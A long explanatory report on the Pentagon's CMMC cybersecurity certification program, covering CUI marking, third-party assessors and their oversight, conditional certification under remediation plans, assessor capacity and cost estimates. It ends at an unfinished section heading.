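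A lack of training is one possible cause. The Pentagon's acquisition university opened an introductory CMMC course in February 2025 that covers the difference between FCI and CUI. By September, 267 people had completed it, according to GAO. The office that runs CMMC hoped that 70 percent of the intended staff, or about 113,000 people, would take it within a year of the program's start. That deadline had not passed when GAO's count ended, but almost nobody had taken the voluntary course with the first contracts containing CMMC requirements only two months away. A separate course for the staff who write contracts, with advice on choosing a level, opened only that September.

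Some staff may have learned the rules elsewhere, and the university also ran webinars. But the Professional Services Council, an industry group, reported "significant variation" in how contracting officers decided whether to require certification. Some of this variation was probably legitimate, because program managers had discretion in the first phase. The council wanted better guidance and training, and it opposed postponing or weakening the requirements.

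### When the prime contractor asks for too much

Prime contractors can raise a supplier's level even when the program office has chosen correctly. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a coalition of commercial technology companies, told the task force that primes impose Level 2 on all their subcontractors, including machine shops that make commercial products and never handle CUI. It attributed this to a lack of confidence. A prime that sets a supplier's level too low may be faulted in an audit, but if it sets the level too high, the supplier pays most of the cost.

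The existing rules already give primes an alternative to demanding Level 2 from every subcontractor. Kate Growley, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, pointed out that the rules direct a prime to consult its contracting officer when it is unsure what counts as CUI. But a prime has little reason to wait for an answer if it can demand Level 2 from everyone. The alliance wanted the Pentagon to make primes properly determine what counts as CUI, which would need no new rule.

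### What small contractors asked Congress for

Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told the House Small Business subcommittee on November 18, 2026, that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems that would keep the company from passing. According to MeriTalk, he said the Pentagon's task force had also concluded that clearer marking offered the best chance of reducing the number of companies facing such costs. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined its short- and medium-term steps by late October.

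Allison Giddens of Win-Tech asked agencies to mark CUI accurately at the source. She also wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government directly whether something is CUI and get an answer by a fixed deadline. This would help a machine shop whose prime contractor demands too much, because the shop now depends on the prime to raise the question. It would also create work for the program offices whose staff had mostly not taken the course.

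The Pentagon also received a proposal for portion marking, in which officials label the sensitive parts of a document separately. This could save a contractor a good deal of money on a 200-page data package with ten pages of CUI. It would help less with the drawings Giddens described, because a heat-treatment shop needs the details that make them sensitive.

Lattie and Dave Dimlich, who runs an IT reseller, suggested leaving the drawings where they are and having suppliers work with them in a secure online environment, so that suppliers would not have to build protected systems of their own. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, had made a similar proposal to the task force, under which a subcontractor that only views CUI on a prime's certified system would face lighter requirements than one that stores it. A supplier's tier would then depend on both how sensitive the information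 is and what the supplier does with it. Giddens thought this could reduce how much information companies keep after bidding, but she said machinists would still need some printed drawings on the shop floor.

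## What an accredited third-party assessor does

Clearer marking would reduce the number of companies that need an outside assessor without changing what the assessor does. The certification procedure remains in the CMMC rule despite the July 2026 suspension, and a company can still pay for an assessment, for example if its prime contractor wants one.

### Hiring an assessor and setting the scope

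The machine shop first hires a C3PAO. It can find one in an online marketplace and sign a private contract without asking the government, according to the accreditation body's August submission to the Pentagon on CMMC reform, reprinted in The Cyber AB's *Cyber AB News* (2026). Under eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the section of the rule on these firms, the C3PAO must assign a lead assessor and at least one other certified assessor. A certified assessor from outside the team must review the team's work.

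The C3PAO then plans the assessment and checks that the shop is ready, so the shop does not pay for an assessment it is bound to fail. DIBCAC similarly screens the companies it assesses. In early 2024 it advised against assessing a company that had applied to become a C3PAO but had misinterpreted the requirements, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025).

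As in a self-assessment, the shop defines the scope first. The rule, as published by eCFR, sorts equipment into categories that determine how closely the assessor looks at it:

- For the file server and office computers that hold drawings, the assessor checks all 110 requirements.
- For a firewall or other equipment that protects those computers, the assessor checks only the requirements relevant to its function.
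- Some computers could hold drawings, but company policy keeps drawings off them. The assessor reads what the security plan says about them and makes a limited check only if something raises questions. The check may not add materially to the length or cost of the assessment.
- For a computer-controlled milling machine, the assessor reads the security plan and does no further checks.
- For computers that the shop has separated from the drawings, the assessor does nothing, although the shop must be able to justify leaving them out.

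A shop can earn its certificate without anyone testing its milling machine, even though the machine may store a complete drawing that contains controlled unclassified information. The rule exempts equipment from this testing if companies cannot fully secure it, which covers much factory machinery, but a foreign intruder could still target that equipment.

### Evidence, with multifactor login as an example

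Assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test whether the safeguards work. They record a result for each of the 320 assessment objectives for the 110 requirements.

Multifactor login has four objectives. The Cyber AB considers it the most effective single control against the stolen passwords and phishing common in attacks on defense contractors. The shop's evidence might look like this:

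| What the assessor must establish | Evidence that would satisfy the objective | Discovery that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has identified its privileged accounts, such as those of administrators | A current list that matches the accounts on the system | A former IT contractor's administrator account is missing from the list |
| Administrators need a second factor when they log in at the machine itself | An administrator logs in at the file server while the assessor watches, and the server asks for a token | The server accepts a password alone |
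| Administrators need a second factor when they log in over the network | The settings require it, and a test login from another computer confirms this | The firewall's control page accepts a password alone |
| Ordinary users need a second factor when they log in over the network | The settings cover every user, and a machinist demonstrates a login | The owner's account is on a list of exemptions |

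Neither a written policy nor a receipt for 30 tokens would by itself satisfy any of the last three objectives. If the owner's account is exempt, the shop fails the requirement even though its other 29 people use a second factor. The assessor may reassess the requirement if the shop produces new evidence during the assessment or within ten business days afterward. This is allowed only if the C3PAO has not yet delivered its findings report and the new evidence does not undermine another requirement the shop has met.

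Some requirements leave more room for disagreement. One requires companies to disable inactive accounts after a defined period. The DoD Inspector General's auditors watched DIBCAC assess three would-be C3PAOs against the 110 requirements and disagreed with two of DIBCAC's 330 findings, both about inactive accounts. One company had only two employees and disabled unused accounts without setting a period. DIBCAC passed it because a firm that small would probably not need to disable either account. The other disabled inactive individual accounts after 90 days but had no process for group accounts, which several people share. DIBCAC passed it too, because its team chief believed that companies were not allowed to use group accounts.

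The agency that houses DIBCAC later conceded the first mistake but disputed the second, saying that the company's cloud service did not allow group accounts. The auditors and DIBCAC agreed on more than 99 percent of the findings, but a candidate failed if it missed one requirement, so by the auditors' reading DIBCAC reached the wrong overall result for two out of three companies.

### From findings to certificate

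After the quality review, the C3PAO uploads the results to a Pentagon database called eMASS, which passes them on to SPRS. The Pentagon thus gets a result for every objective rather than only a total score. The company receives a findings report and, if it passes, a certificate.

The shop must keep its evidence files for six years, but the Pentagon does not receive them. The shop must also give the C3PAO a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. An investigator can use the hash to check whether the shop later replaced a screenshot, but not whether the original screenshot was misleading.

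A contractor that disagrees with a finding can appeal to the C3PAO. Either side can then take the dispute to The Cyber AB, whose decision is final. Contractors have no reason to appeal findings that are too lenient.

The Pentagon has a separate way to correct lenient findings. It can investigate a certificate after a report from anyone who knows how the company handles security, and it can send DIBCAC to reassess the company. If DIBCAC finds that the company does not comply, that finding overrides the certificate. This process depends on somebody noticing and reporting the problem, since the rule does not require DIBCAC to recheck a regular sample of certified companies.

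### Who checks the assessors

Before a C3PAO can issue certificates, it must satisfy The Cyber AB. According to The Cyber AB's applicant page, *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization*, a firm must pay a $6,000 application fee, pass a background check and a foreign ownership review, attend an interview and sign a code of conduct. DIBCAC also assesses the firm's own systems against the 110 requirements and repeats the assessment every three years.

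DIBCAC's assessment can be a serious obstacle. One candidate it assessed in December 2022 had not adequately implemented 23 of the 110 requirements. The firm appealed without sending supporting documents, and DIBCAC upheld its findings. But passing mainly shows that a C3PAO can protect its clients' information, and a firm with an excellent network could still be poor at assessing other firms' networks.

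That skill depends on the individual assessors, whom a separate organization trains, examines and certifies. A subsidiary of The Cyber AB used to fill this role. In December 2025, The Cyber AB announced that it was transferring the role to ISACA, a professional association, and it planned to finish by April 1, 2026, according to GAO. Certified assessors need at least three years of experience in cybersecurity and one in auditing or assessment. Lead assessors need five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing or assessment.

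C3PAOs must also meet an international standard for inspection bodies, but they have 27 months after authorization to do so and can issue certificates in the meantime. The Inspector General put The Cyber AB's deadline for meeting the standard for accreditation bodies at December 2026 at the earliest. The first few years of certification have depended heavily on how carefully The Cyber AB chose C3PAOs.

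The Inspector General reviewed 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that The Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of them. At four firms, it had not verified that the person in charge of quality control held the required certification. The Cyber AB's chief executive said it had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not think the job needed technical skills. Pentagon officials had told The Cyber AB about the requirement but never put it in writing.

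The Cyber AB also had a weak method of checking that firms employed the people they claimed to. For seven assessors and ten quality control leads, it asked for a business email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. A former employee whose account was still open could have passed this check.

The Pentagon answered some of the criticisms by reporting that all authorized C3PAOs had provided the signed documents and noting that the 2024 rule requires a certified assessor to do the quality review. Officials also said every C3PAO would have to be authorized again before working under the revised program. But the Pentagon did not agree to have The Cyber AB check employment records, and it preferred to rely on the international standards rather than set up its own quality check of the authorization process. Five of the ten recommendations were unresolved when the audit came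 out in January 2025.

The audit shows that the Pentagon had little basis for assuming that a firm on The Cyber AB's list had the staff it claimed. It does not show that the C3PAOs did poor assessments, because contractors began to receive Level 2 certificates only in early 2025 and the auditors had none to test.

### The contractor chooses and pays

The conflict-of-interest rules mainly stop people from assessing companies they have advised. eCFR's *Accreditation Body* bars anyone who has helped a company prepare for a CMMC assessment from taking part in that company's certification for three years. Assessors must avoid conflicts of interest, including apparent ones, and report them to The Cyber AB in writing. Employees and directors who leave The Cyber AB must stay out of CMMC work for a year. The Pentagon approves these policies and can review The Cyber AB's decisions.

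Under these rules, the contractor still chooses and pays its assessor, and a C3PAO may advise some contractors while it assesses others. Suppose two C3PAOs charge the same price, but one accepts a screenshot of the login settings and the other insists on watching people log in. A company that mainly wants a certificate has a reason to choose the first, so the stricter firm could lose business even if nobody asks for a favor or breaks a rule.

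A C3PAO that is too lenient risks losing its authorization if someone reports it, and the quality reviewer may catch careless work. But the reviewer works on behalf of the C3PAO, which wants the contractor to come back in three years. The Pentagon could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning assessors to contractors, or by having DIBCAC reassess a random sample of certified companies. Random checks would leave the market as it is and would also show whether lenient assessment is actually a problem.

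### Government assessors at Level 3

At Level 3, DIBCAC does the assessment, and the company cannot choose another assessor. Before asking for the assessment, the company must have a Level 2 certificate, with no requirements outstanding, from a C3PAO. DIBCAC checks 24 extra requirements, including a security operations center that works around the clock and, at least once a year, a penetration test, in which experts try to break into the system. It also assesses factory equipment such as the milling machine, for which the C3PAO reviewed only the paperwork. A company that disagrees with the outcome has 21 days to appeal to a review team at DIBCAC.

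DIBCAC may recheck any of the 110 Level 2 requirements during this visit, and it can pause or end the assessment if it finds one unmet. Level 3 therefore gives government assessors a chance to find what a C3PAO missed. Counting these cases would help in judging the quality of private assessments, although the count would cover only companies with the most critical CUI, and a network may have changed since the C3PAO assessed it. The suspension has largely stopped this evidence from being collected.

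Replacing C3PAOs with DIBCAC would stop contractors from choosing their own assessors. Assessors would still make mistakes, as the dispute over inactive accounts shows, and DIBCAC would have to become much larger.

### FedRAMP's assessors and Microsoft's cloud

FedRAMP's 3PAOs also work for the companies they assess. A private accreditation body has traditionally checked them against the same international standard for inspection bodies that C3PAOs must meet. In a full assessment under the older Rev5 route, the 3PAO tests the provider's controls and conducts a penetration test, in which it tries to break into the service. CMMC Level 2 does not require a penetration test, although The Cyber AB has suggested adding one if the government can make it affordable.

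Government reviewers can ask for more evidence or reject the 3PAO's assessment report, so a lenient assessor alone cannot approve a service. This protection works only if the government is willing to refuse a provider that has not answered its questions.

ProPublica reported that in late 2024, government reviewers of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government information, found a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and had little confidence in their ability to assess the system's security. Microsoft had tried for years to explain how it protected information moving between its servers, but the reviewers were not satisfied. FedRAMP authorized the service anyway, a decision ProPublica called "highly unusual" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*).

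ProPublica also identified a potential conflict of interest in companies paying their own assessors. But a more independent assessor might not have changed the result in this case, because the government's own reviewers had already seen the problem. FedRAMP approved GCC High even though its reviewers could not establish that it was secure. Their doubts do not prove that the service was insecure.

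If a contractor keeps its drawings in a cloud service that FedRAMP has authorized at Moderate or above, the CMMC assessor (C3PAO) accepts that authorization and assesses the contractor's side of the connection. The Cyber AB uses GCC High, a Microsoft government cloud service, to protect its own CUI.

### The assessors' defense

The Cyber AB told the Pentagon in August 2026 that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It argued that the Pentagon could only trust contractors' own assessments, inspect the contractors itself or use private assessors. It said that self-assessment had already failed and that the Pentagon could not build an inspection service large enough to replace the private firms. It added that about 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025. About 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, and they had met the same 110 requirements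 that small contractors find difficult.

The Cyber AB has an interest in this argument, since it runs the accreditation system and collects fees from C3PAOs. The number of certificates shows that companies can pass, but not that the assessors were right to pass them. Many small businesses have also met the requirements, but C3PAOs specialize in cybersecurity and most machine shops do not.

The Cyber AB's account of its own network is more persuasive. The Cyber AB admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous and less attentive to detail than the outside assessments that followed. It attributed this partly to a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor performance. An outside assessor does not have this problem. But The Cyber AB also learned a good deal from a practice assessment it paid for before DIBCAC arrived,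 and contractors can buy that kind of help without a certification requirement.

But the Cyber AB also said in its submission that it had received strong advice to use particular wording and formats in order to pass, and had carried out exercises solely to satisfy assessors' expectations. It thought much of this documentation did little for its security. This criticism deserves weight because it comes from the organization that oversees the assessors. A contractor with good security could fail an assessment because its paperwork is poorly written.

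The Cyber AB proposed letting a single lead assessor, backed by the separate quality reviewer, assess contractors with small, well-organized systems. This would make certification cheaper, but the lead assessor would no longer have a certified colleague on the team to question a doubtful finding. Under the proposal, contractors would still choose and pay their assessors.

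## Conditional certification with requirements still unmet

A company can win a contract at CMMC Level 2 without a perfect score. If its remaining gaps are few and minor enough, it gets a conditional status for up to 180 days and can start work while it closes them. It must list the gaps in a remediation plan, officially called a plan of action and milestones. Conditional status applies to self-assessments as well as certifications, so it remained available after the July 2026 suspension.

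The revised program, CMMC 2.0, introduced remediation plans, according to Inside Cybersecurity. Before the Pentagon had settled the details, DIBCAC's head, John Ellis, said that some requirements would be mandatory and that companies would need a minimum score. This approach was more lenient than refusing every company with a gap, but stricter than the older reporting system, which had no passing score. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery listed the minimum score, the mandatory requirements and the 180-day deadline among the significant changes to that system.

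### What a company may leave open

Section 170.21 of the CMMC rule, first published in the Federal Register, sets three conditions for conditional status at Level 2:

- The company must score at least 80 percent of the maximum, or 88 out of 110.
- Each open requirement must be worth only one point. The exception is encryption that lacks federal validation, which costs three points. A company that doesn't encrypt at all loses five and cannot defer the problem.
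- The company must already meet six named requirements. It must have a system security plan, control connections to outside systems, keep CUI off public sites, escort visitors, log who enters the building, and manage keys and other access devices.

A company can postpone testing its response to a cyberattack but not escorting its visitors, apparently because of Level 1, which allows no open items. Five of the six named requirements are worth one point at Level 2 and also belong to Level 1. The other Level 1 requirements are worth three or five points, so the one-point limit already prevents companies from postponing them. Without the list, a company holding weapon drawings could have postponed a safeguard that a company holding only delivery schedules must have in place.

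That leaves 46 one-point requirements that a company may defer, plus the encryption exception. Because the company must score at least 88 points, it can defer at most 22 of the one-point requirements at once.

Level 3 is scored differently, with each of its 24 extra requirements worth one point. A company must score at least 80 percent, which means meeting 20 of them. Those 20 must include seven that can't be deferred, such as the round-the-clock security operations center and the incident response team. The annual penetration test is not among the seven, so a company could get conditional status for work involving the Pentagon's most critical unclassified designs before any expert had tried to break into its network. Programs cannot currently require Level 3.

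### A score of 88 that passes and a score of 107 that fails

Suppose that two companies want the same contract.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Open requirements | 22 one-point requirements, all deferrable | Multifactor login, which covers only administrators and remote users |
| Requirements met | 88 | 109 |
| Points lost | 22 | 3 |
| Score | 88 | 107 |
| Conditional status | Yes | No |

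Company B has almost finished, but it must set up multifactor authentication for its remaining users before it can qualify for conditional certification. It would have lost five points if it had started with ordinary users and left out administrators and remote users, according to the DoD CIO briefing *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*.

The same conditions would keep the 30-person machine shop that scored 84 from qualifying. Scanning its network for vulnerabilities would raise its score to 89, but it would also have to finish setting up multifactor login, analyze its logs, control USB sticks and carry out a risk assessment. It would then score 105 and could defer its other three gaps: the unvalidated encryption, the missing alert for failed logging and the untested incident response.

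### Do the weights justify the result?

The rule treats one serious gap as worse than 22 minor ones. This is reasonable in principle, because an intruder needs only one way in, and a high total score can hide it. Whether the rule is right for these two companies depends on how the requirements are weighted.

Company B requires a second factor for remote users, so its gap is narrower than if it had no multifactor login. A criminal who tricked a machinist into revealing a password could not log in from outside with the password alone. But an intruder who had already infected one office computer could use the password to reach others.

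The weights have some support from people who have had to meet the requirements. When the Pentagon asked which controls reduced risk most, The Cyber AB (2026) ranked access control, logging and monitoring, and patching just after multifactor login. The scoring rule assigns five points to central requirements in each of these areas. However, this is only one organization's view, and The Cyber AB helps run the program.

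The scoring rule in the eCFR relates the weights to NIST's division of the requirements into basic and derived ones, but it includes no data on how often failing each requirement has led to a breach. The weights are therefore expert judgments, and a two-point difference does not reflect a measured difference in risk.

A bigger weakness is that the method adds up gaps as if they were independent. Company A's 22 gaps might include these four:

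- Staff can install their own software.
- The company does not act on the vulnerabilities its scans find.
- No alert goes out if logging fails.
- The company has never tested its incident response.

An employee could install an infected program that exploits a known flaw at a company whose network logs stopped recording weeks earlier and that has never practiced responding to an attack. Together, the four gaps lower the company's score by four points, but each makes the others more dangerous. This risk is partly limited because a company that left serious flaws uncorrected would probably also fail a separate five-point requirement.

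The encryption exception is harder to explain by the weights alone. Unvalidated encryption and partial multifactor login each lose a company three points, but only the encryption can be fixed after conditional certification. A plausible reason is that a company depends on its software supplier for a validated product but can hand out login tokens itself. The exception matters in practice because validated encryption topped DIBCAC's ranking of the requirements that companies most often failed.

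Refusing conditional certification to Company B is defensible, because it can fix its gap fairly quickly. The case for granting it to Company A is weaker, because the rules don't require anyone to consider what an attacker could do by combining the company's 22 gaps.

### Closing the plan

If Company A gets conditional status on March 1, it has until August 28 to close all 22 gaps. The closeout assessment covers only those 22 requirements, not the 88 the company had already met. A senior official must submit an affirmation when the company gets conditional status and another after the closeout assessment.

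The type of original assessment determines who does the closeout. After a self-assessment, the company checks its own repairs and posts the result in SPRS. After a certification assessment, a C3PAO must check the repairs and upload the results within the 180 days, so the company has to finish the repairs early enough to leave time for both. At Level 3, DIBCAC does the check.

The Pentagon also learns less about the gaps from a self-assessment than from a C3PAO's results. The company reports its score, whether it used a remediation plan, and the plan's status, but not which requirements are unmet. A program manager who sees a self-assessed score of 88 therefore can't tell from SPRS whether the company has the four gaps described above or 22 less worrying ones.

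If Company A misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, and it cannot win further contracts that require Level 2 for that system until it gets a new status. Work under an existing contract does not stop automatically, because the rule provides only that "standard contractual remedies will apply". The Pentagon's contracting rule, in the Federal Register (2025), repeats the 180-day limit.

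A company may be able to avoid the deadline for closing its gaps by assessing itself again. A conditional status counts as a CMMC status, and nothing in section 170.21 bars the company from claiming a second one for the same gaps. A contracting officer might object, and the company's official would have to sign another affirmation. Limiting companies to one conditional status for each gap would prevent this.

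A company does not postpone its next assessment by waiting until the last day to close its plan. Under the Department of War's current instructions, the three years of final status run from the date of the conditional status. If Company A closes its plan in late August, its final status still expires three years after March 1.

### Gaps that appear later

The 180-day deadline for fixing gaps found in the assessment does not apply to temporary deficiencies that the company is correcting under an operational plan of action. For example, a software update might break multifactor login after the company has set it up for everyone. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), an assessment firm's summary of the rule, explains that the company chooses the format and contents of this plan, which has no remediation timeline.

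Company B could not properly use an operational plan, because it never finished setting up multifactor login. But if, in a self-assessment, it called this gap a temporary deficiency, its score would rise from 107 to 110 and it would have no 180-day deadline.

FedRAMP treats open gaps as a normal part of running a cloud service. Authorized services carry remediation plans "by design", as the security vendor PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* puts it. These plans suit a service that an agency may use for years, since new flaws will keep appearing after the first assessment. However, the Pentagon permits no such plans for services that qualify only as equivalent to FedRAMP.

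The larger difference is that an agency official judges a cloud provider's gaps, while CMMC applies the same conditions to every company at a given level. The official could accept a gap like Company B's for a system that holds little sensitive information and refuse it for another system. CMMC's outcomes are more predictable, but its rules leave no room for this judgment. Discretion also has risks, as when FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts.

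### How many companies have used it

Only about 4 percent of certificates were conditional in February 2026. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*, a consultancy's account of figures presented at a town hall, lists 36 conditional certificates and 896 final ones, with another 110 assessments in progress.

The share of companies that had ever used a remediation plan was probably higher, because a company that closes its plan is then counted in the final group. The count also excludes companies that failed outright, as Company B would. Companies that sought certification before it became a regular condition of award may have been unusually well prepared, so the 4 percent is a poor guide to how the average contractor would do.

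The Cyber AB's later total of about 2,000 certificates does not separate conditional from final ones. No figures are readily available on how many companies closed their plans in time or how many have conditional status from a self-assessment. SPRS records whether a company used a plan and whether it complied, so the Pentagon should be able to calculate both. Without these figures, it is hard to know whether the 180-day limit is too short, too long or widely ignored.

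### Is conditional status a good bargain?

The main argument for conditional certification is that requiring full compliance first would be wasteful. A supplier with 109 requirements in place could lose a contract because it had never rehearsed its incident response, and the Army could lose the only company that makes a part. The last few requirements may also take time for reasons outside the company's control, as with validated encryption.

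Conditional status should also make companies more honest about small problems. Company A can report 88 and still win the contract, so it has less reason to exaggerate than if it needed 110. Company B's gap is too serious for conditional status, so it would lose the contract by honestly reporting 107 and is still tempted to claim 110.

Conditional status lets sensitive work begin on a system with known weaknesses. Company A may receive the drawings on the first day of that status, and if someone steals them in the second month, closing the gaps in the sixth will not get them back. Section 170.21 does not limit what information a company may receive in the meantime. A program office could reduce the risk by holding back the most sensitive drawings until the closeout, but this would delay some of the work that conditional status was meant to allow.

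Deferral is also unfair to competitors. A company that paid to meet all 110 requirements before bidding may lose to one that postponed 22 of them until it had won the contract.

These drawbacks are easier to accept if someone outside the company confirms that it has closed the gaps. Under the certification route, a C3PAO does this for a short list of requirements and by a fixed deadline. While the suspension lasts, a company may itself decide that its gaps are minor, start work, and then decide that it has fixed them.

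## The cost of certification and the shortage of assessors

When the Pentagon suspended third-party certification in July 2026, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". She said these problems were pushing small businesses out of defense work (MeriTalk, 2026). The costs are real, but most of the money appears to go to safeguards that contractors must have even without certification. The shortage is more doubtful, because assessors seem to have had spare capacity that summer.

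### How many assessors there were

In December 2025, a month after CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts, there were 92 authorized C3PAOs, according to GAO. Another 14 firms had passed DIBCAC's assessment and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them. Of the 633 certified assessors, 290 could lead an assessment.

The number of assessors was growing quickly. ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) put it at 314 in February 2025, and Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) put it at 1,013 in June 2026, including 596 lead assessors. By August, The Cyber AB counted more than 1,100 assessors working for just over 110 C3PAOs.

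### How many assessments contractors would need

PreVeil estimates that about 80,000 companies would need an assessment. If each needed a certificate every three years, assessors would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year. Each of the 290 lead assessors would have had to do 92 of them, or one every four days, weekends included.

This calculation assumes that every lead assessor does the work full time, that the assessments are spread evenly over the three years and that every company passes on the first attempt. The number of companies is also uncertain. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes an IT company's chief executive who put it at 100,000, while a CyberSheath press release on Business Wire gave 118,000.

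Summit 7 assumes that a team completes two assessments a month, or 24 a year, allowing for vacations and scheduling. A pace of one assessment every four days is far too fast.

But the Pentagon planned to phase CMMC in. For the first three years, its acquisition rule in the Federal Register let program managers choose whether to apply CMMC to a contract. After that, it would apply to every contractor that handles FCI or CUI on its own systems, except on purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf items.

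In the 2024 program rule, also in the Federal Register, the Pentagon forecast that C3PAOs would complete 135 assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. These figures probably leave out small businesses, because they follow an estimate that 8,350 medium and large companies would need certification. Summit 7's comparison with the forecast implies a first-year total of about 500. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* shows the number of small companies affected by CMMC at any level rising in almost the same proportions as the forecast over the first three years, so it is reasonable to scale up the whole forecast to match a first-year total of 500.

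The table compares the scaled forecast with the number of assessments that C3PAOs could have done. The capacity figures use the average number of assessors in each year, assuming that the number kept rising by 380 every six months, as it did between December 2025 and June 2026. They also use Summit 7's estimates that each team completes 24 assessments a year and needs two and a half assessors, counting half of a quality reviewer's time. Summit 7 halves the capacity because many certified assessors are not doing assessments.

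| Year of the rollout | Assessments needed | Average number of assessors | Capacity with half the assessors active | Capacity with all of them active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, from November 2025 | 500 | 950 | 4,600 | 9,100 |
| Second | 2,500 | 1,710 | 8,200 | 16,400 |
| Third | 8,300 | 2,470 | 11,900 | 23,700 |
| Fourth | 16,500 | 3,230 | 15,500 | 31,000 |

On these figures, the Pentagon would have had enough assessors until at least November 2028. The Cyber AB's claim that capacity would be sufficient by the end of 2028 is therefore plausible, but it depends on slightly more than half of the certified assessors doing assessments.

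The forecast of demand may be too low. Contractors earned 1,265 certificates between November 2025 and June 2026, about two and a half times what the Pentagon seems to have expected for the whole first year. If demand stayed that far above the forecast, there would be too few assessors in the third year if only half of them were active, and in the fourth year even if all of them were. But some of these companies may have sought certification earlier than they had to, which would reduce demand later.

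### Was there a shortage in 2026?

Summit 7 estimated that C3PAOs could have completed about 405 assessments in June 2026, even with half the assessors inactive. Contractors earned 279 certificates that month, a record. The company concluded that contractors were not ready, because many had never put in place the safeguards their contracts already required.

The experts Host interviewed complained of long waits and wanted many more C3PAOs, while Summit 7 estimated that there was spare capacity. Both could be correct if well-known C3PAOs had waiting lists while others had open slots. Summit 7's estimate also depends heavily on a rate of two assessments a month, which it assumed and did not measure.

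Both accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in them, so that interest is not a reason to prefer either one. Summit 7 sells help with compliance and benefits if contractors believe they are unprepared. CyberSheath published its figure of 118,000 companies when announcing a partnership that it presented as an answer to the shortage.

The early results fit Summit 7's explanation better. According to ISI, contractors passed 269 of the 277 assessments completed by July 2025. If many unprepared companies had booked assessments, more would have failed. But C3PAOs check a company's readiness before they begin, and the companies that volunteered first were probably the best prepared.

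### Why there were so few assessors at the start

A firm that wanted to become a C3PAO had to spend money years before it could earn any. The Cyber AB complains that C3PAOs could not issue certificates for three years while the Pentagon rewrote the rules. A defense contractor may be able to charge some of its compliance costs to the government, but a C3PAO without Pentagon contracts cannot. It must also pass a DIBCAC assessment, which it cannot use to qualify for those contracts.

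That assessment also slowed growth in the number of firms. In December 2025, 28 candidates were in the queue, but the number of authorized C3PAOs rose by only about 20 in the next eight months.

Individual assessors also had to wait for approval. By July 2025, 939 people had applied to become certified assessors, and 455 had been approved. Every assessor needs a government background investigation, which The Cyber AB says takes several months and has become a bottleneck. Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap January* warned that a lapse in federal funding would delay these investigations further. Some of the applicants who had not been approved may also have lacked the required experience, particularly those who wanted to lead assessments.

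A move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard could take up assessors' time again. Officials told GAO that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year.

### No plan for running out of assessors

GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for handling a shortage of assessors. Pentagon officials said they had not assessed this risk because it was outside their control, and that they had not known they needed to document it. GAO replied that, under the Pentagon's own risk guide, programs should have contingency plans for such risks.

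Pentagon officials intended to rely on waivers. GAO objected that waivers would not address the shortage of assessors. The Pentagon's January 2025 memo on waivers also advises against them for work that is restricted to cleared defense contractors, meaning those the government has approved to handle classified information. A machine shop that supplied such a contractor would still need its certificate, even if it could not find an assessor.

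The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document these risks and plan for them. Four months later it suspended the certification requirement altogether. The suspension gave C3PAOs much less reason to hire assessors than a waiver would have, because a waiver would have excused only the bidders on one contract.

### What the cost figures count

Estimates of the cost of CMMC run from about $4,000 to nearly $600,000, mainly because they count different things.

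| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 to $117,768 | The Pentagon, in GAO's report | One assessment, depending on the type |
| About $105,000 | The Pentagon, cited by Holland & Knight | One third-party assessment |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | PreVeil | One assessment |
| $40,000 to $70,000 | PreVeil | Consultants' work on the documents for an assessment |
| $148,200 | Holland & Knight | A small business's first-year cost of putting missing safeguards in place |
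| $543,400 | Holland & Knight | The same for a larger company |
| Just under $200,000 | Lyndon Lattie of SmartCert | Preparation, assessment and fixes for a five-person company |
| Nearly $600,000 | The Small Business Administration, cited by Holland & Knight | One company's compliance costs |

Holland & Knight's figures for a small business add up to about $253,000 for the first year of safeguards and one assessment. Lattie's quote is reasonably close to that, given that his company is tiny, but it comes to $40,000 per employee. Much of the cost of writing policies and setting up a secure network does not depend on company size, so larger companies tend to spend less per employee. A 30-person machine shop that paid twice Lattie's quote would spend about $13,000 per employee.

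The Small Business Administration's figure is more than twice the total for a small business and closer to Holland & Knight's figure for a larger company. It may include several years of running costs or describe an unusually expensive case, so it is a poor guide to what a typical small supplier would pay for certification.

Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reported that Davies cited the agency's research when she announced the suspension. The same day, the Pentagon asked contractors to name their five most prohibitive costs or burdens, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). It would have been better to get those answers before announcing the suspension.

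The Pentagon's estimate of the price of an assessment is at least twice PreVeil's, possibly because it includes the time the contractor's own staff spend on the assessment, while PreVeil's covers only the assessor's fee. Even at PreVeil's price, assessing 80,000 companies would cost between $2.4 billion and $4 billion.

### Should the cost of safeguards count?

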